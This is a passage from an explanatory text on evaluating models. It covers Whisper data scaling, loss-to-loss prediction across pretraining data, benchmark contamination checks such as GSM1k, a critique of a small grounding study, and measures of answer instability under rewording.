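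With more training data, a mid-sized Whisper model's average error on English recordings fell from 30.5% when trained on about 3,400 hours of audio to 10.9% with 54,000 hours and 9.9% with all 680,000. But average error alone doesn't show whether the extra data made the model more robust or only better at transcription in general. Distinguishing the two would require plotting average error against LibriSpeech error for each amount of data.

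The scores also depend on how the evaluator cleans up the transcripts. Whisper was not trained on the datasets' formatting conventions, so Radford and colleagues wrote rules that remove harmless differences, such as whether a contraction contains a space. On several datasets, the rules cut the error rate by up to half. The researchers applied them to both systems, but developed them by looking for cases where the usual scoring penalised Whisper unfairly, and they warn that the rules may suit Whisper's transcription style. Rescoring both systems with rules that someone else wrote would show how much the choice of rules affects the comparison.

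### Predicting one loss from another

Accuracy is a poor measure for a language model that is still guessing on a difficult test. Its loss can be more informative, because the probability it gives to the right answer may rise long before that answer becomes its first choice. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used over 6,000 checkpoints (copies saved during training) to study how a model's losses on two datasets are related. On question-answering tests, they measured the loss on the correct answer only. The relation is close to a shifted power law:

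loss on B ≈ K · (loss on A − E_A)^κ + E_B

E_A and E_B are the lowest losses that models with this training data could reach on A and B. The researchers estimated these from how each loss falls as training compute grows, then fitted K and κ. For example, with E_A = 2, E_B = 3, K = 1.5 and κ = 0.8, a model with a loss of 3.0 on A should have a loss of 4.5 on B. If its loss on A falls to 2.5, its loss on B should fall to 3.86.

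Subtracting the two minimums and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(loss on B − E_B) = ln K + κ · ln(loss on A − E_A)

This line can serve as a baseline, as the logit line does for accuracies. Since a lower loss is better, the equivalent of effective robustness is the expected loss minus the actual loss.

Losses per token are not comparable between models that divide text into different tokens. For comparisons between tokenizers, Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore divided the loss by the number of bytes in the text. They then changed one part of the training at a time:

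- **Pretraining data.** Switching between three large text collections moved the curve substantially. Models trained on a deduplicated copy of one collection also followed a slightly different curve from models trained on the original.
- **Tokenizer and architecture.** These made little difference, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text in a very different way.
- **Model size, context length and optimisation settings.** These had almost no effect within the ranges tested.

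Average losses for four of the models show the contrast. Each had seen about 8 billion tokens:

| Model | Pretraining data | Loss on general text | Loss on question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, 421 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama, 417 million parameters | C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 |
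| Mamba, 421 million parameters | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same loss on general text, but the one trained on educational pages has a much lower loss on the five tests. More than four fifths of that difference comes from MMLU, a test of exam-style questions on many subjects. On two of the other tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, the model trained on C4 does slightly better. So training data can help on some tests and hurt on others, and an average over tests may mostly reflect one of them.

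Architecture also has some effect. With FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's test loss is 0.16 lower than Llama's despite a slightly higher loss on general text, and a smaller pair of models shows the same pattern. Some ready-made models also deviated from the expected curve, possibly because they use the same weights to read and predict tokens. The researchers trained main models of only about 420 million parameters and ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama for only a few steps. They think larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but the experiments don't establish this.

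### Choosing reference models for language

These results suggest grouping pretrained language models by their pretraining data. Within a group, models of different sizes and architectures can share a baseline, and checkpoints from a few training runs can fill out its range with little extra compute. A mixed collection of popular models is a poor reference set because each may follow its own curve.

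Awadalla and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned models followed a single trend even though they had been pretrained on different text collections. This is probably because all of them were then fine-tuned on the whole of SQuAD. The first things to match are therefore the fine-tuning data and method for fine-tuned models, and the pretraining data for models used without fine-tuning.

Outsiders can't form such groups for the many commercial models whose training data are secret. They can still compare each model's score on a public test with its score on new questions of the same kind.

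### Freshly written copies of public tests

A model that has memorised the answers to a public test should do worse on a new test of equal difficulty. For example, when researchers plotted SQuAD leaderboard systems' scores on the public development set against their scores on the hidden test set, three systems that had trained on the development set lay away from the line formed by the other systems.

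Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied this idea to GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The baseline is the model's own GSM8K score, which is only fair if the two sets are equally hard, so they checked this in several ways:

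- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two older models whose training data predate GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets. This is weak evidence, because both are poor at arithmetic and have little accuracy to lose.

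Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. With about 1,200 problems in each set and an accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error for a difference is about 4 points, so a small drop in one model could be due to chance. The drop in nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families is stronger evidence. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop, but that finding doesn't carry over to current models. GSM8K is no longer a good way to check them, since top models already scored above 95% on it in 2024.

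A drop does not prove memorisation, because the new problems could equally be harder in some way nobody matched, or the model could have adapted to GSM8K's style (*Excess Separability*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by measuring the probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K test problems. Models that gave the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though they gave the problems a high probability and their training data are known to contain a few of them. Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it, for example by collecting similar problems or choosing the checkpoint that scores best.

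A drop also does not mean that a model has only memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Researchers in 2026 found signs of memorisation in newer models too. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a memorisation test to four small models. The test flagged 21% to 78% of GSM8K samples, depending on the model, but none in a copy that kept the wording and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operators. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions to refer to things indirectly. The accuracy of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. However, indirect questions may simply be harder, and the 100 questions covered six subjects, with only about 17 questions in each.

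In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported that some base models (models before any fine-tuning) can reproduce complete questions and reference answers from public tests without seeing them in the prompt. Giving the models no credit for these questions substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking across 20 benchmarks. Base models therefore can't be assumed to be uncontaminated baselines.

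Giving no credit for leaked questions is a harsh correction, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 leaked questions right and 560 of 800 others. Its raw accuracy is 74%, which falls to 56% if leaked questions earn nothing. Leaving those questions out gives 70%, which is a better estimate of performance on new questions as long as the leaked ones are of typical difficulty.

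Even a model with clean training data can find the answers if it is allowed to search the web during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) lists this "search-time contamination" among recent concerns. A private copy of the test protects against both this and training contamination, but only while it stays private. If nobody can write a new copy, an evaluator can look for suspicious changes in scores over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares several benchmarks to detect whether scores on one of them became inflated after its release.

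### Adjusting for accuracy with only eight models

A fitted trend needs many reference models, but studies of models that handle both video and text often include only a few. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization...*, tested eight models on three benchmarks to see whether models do better on shifted data if their written reasoning matches the video. Their grounding score is the share of claims in a reasoning step that automatic image and video tools could confirm, averaged across steps.

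Grounding had a correlation of 0.83 with how well performance held up on shifted data. But better models also have better grounding, so the researchers adjusted for ID accuracy with a partial correlation. If g is grounding, h is how well performance holds up, and a is ID accuracy, then

partial correlation = (r_gh − r_ga · r_ha) / √((1 − r_ga²)(1 − r_ha²))

This is the same as fitting one line that predicts h from accuracy and another that predicts g from accuracy, then correlating the deviations from the two lines. It tests whether models that hold up better than their accuracy predicts are also better grounded than it predicts. The correlation was 0.68.

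That figure is fragile. The 24 data points come from only eight models, and on STAR, the video question-answering benchmark, the published scores give a correlation of 0.99 between grounding and accuracy. Adjusting for accuracy therefore leaves almost no variation in grounding, and tiny changes in the correlations can reverse the sign of the result. For example, if r_ga is 0.99 and r_ha is 0.95, the partial correlation is +0.44 when r_gh is 0.96 but −0.24 when r_gh is 0.93.

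The researchers also compared pairs of models whose accuracies are within one point of each other, and report that the better-grounded model always lost less. Their own tables contradict this. These are the five pairs that qualify, with accuracy or success rate on the original data and the drop on shifted data:

| Benchmark | Better-grounded model | Score (%), drop | Other model | Score (%), drop |
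|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR (video questions) | InternVL2-7B | 72.1, 8.9 | Video-LLaVA | 71.4, **8.6** |
| R2R (indoor navigation) | InternVL2-7B | 63.4, 9.1 | Video-LLaVA | 62.7, **8.6** |
| R2R | LLaVA-1.6 | 64.1, **8.4** | InternVL2-7B | 63.4, 9.1 |
| R2R | GPT-4V | 65.1, **6.8** | LLaVA-1.6 | 64.1, 8.4 |
| TEACh (household tasks) | InternVL2-7B | 53.6, 7.5 | Video-LLaVA | 52.8, **7.2** |

The better-grounded model lost more in three of the five pairs. All three involve the same two models, so they are not independent evidence against the idea either. Matched pairs are still a sensible method for small studies because readers can check every comparison. Here they show a problem that the partial correlation hides.

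### Comparing a model with its own answer to the same question

A model can get the same average score on two versions of a test even if many of its individual answers change. It might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly in their original wording and 70 after rewording, while 15 answers go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The raw gap would be zero, but users who phrase a question differently could get a different answer.

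Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, propose measuring these changes directly. The baseline is the model's answer to the original prompt. They then change the prompt's politeness, spacing, punctuation, length or sentence form without changing its meaning, and measure how far each new answer is from the first. With Δᵥ for the change under variation v, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the instability for one prompt is

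instability = √(average of Δᵥ² over all variations)

They tested eleven models with 16 prompts from each of six datasets. The results for three commercial models depend on how one measures the change:

| Model | Instability in wording | Instability in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | **0.312** | 0.105 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | **0.056** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most consistent in wording and GPT-5.4 the most consistent in meaning. Meaning matters more to most users, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the wording score may penalise harmless paraphrases.

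Neither score measures whether the answers are right. A model that always replied "I don't know" would have an instability of zero, just as a very weak classifier can have a small raw gap. Omar and colleagues accept that good benchmark performance is also necessary, so an evaluator should report accuracy on the original and reworded prompts along with the instability. For questions with a definite answer, the most useful addition is the share the model gets right under every wording. In the example with 100 questions, that share is 55%, although accuracy is 70% both times.
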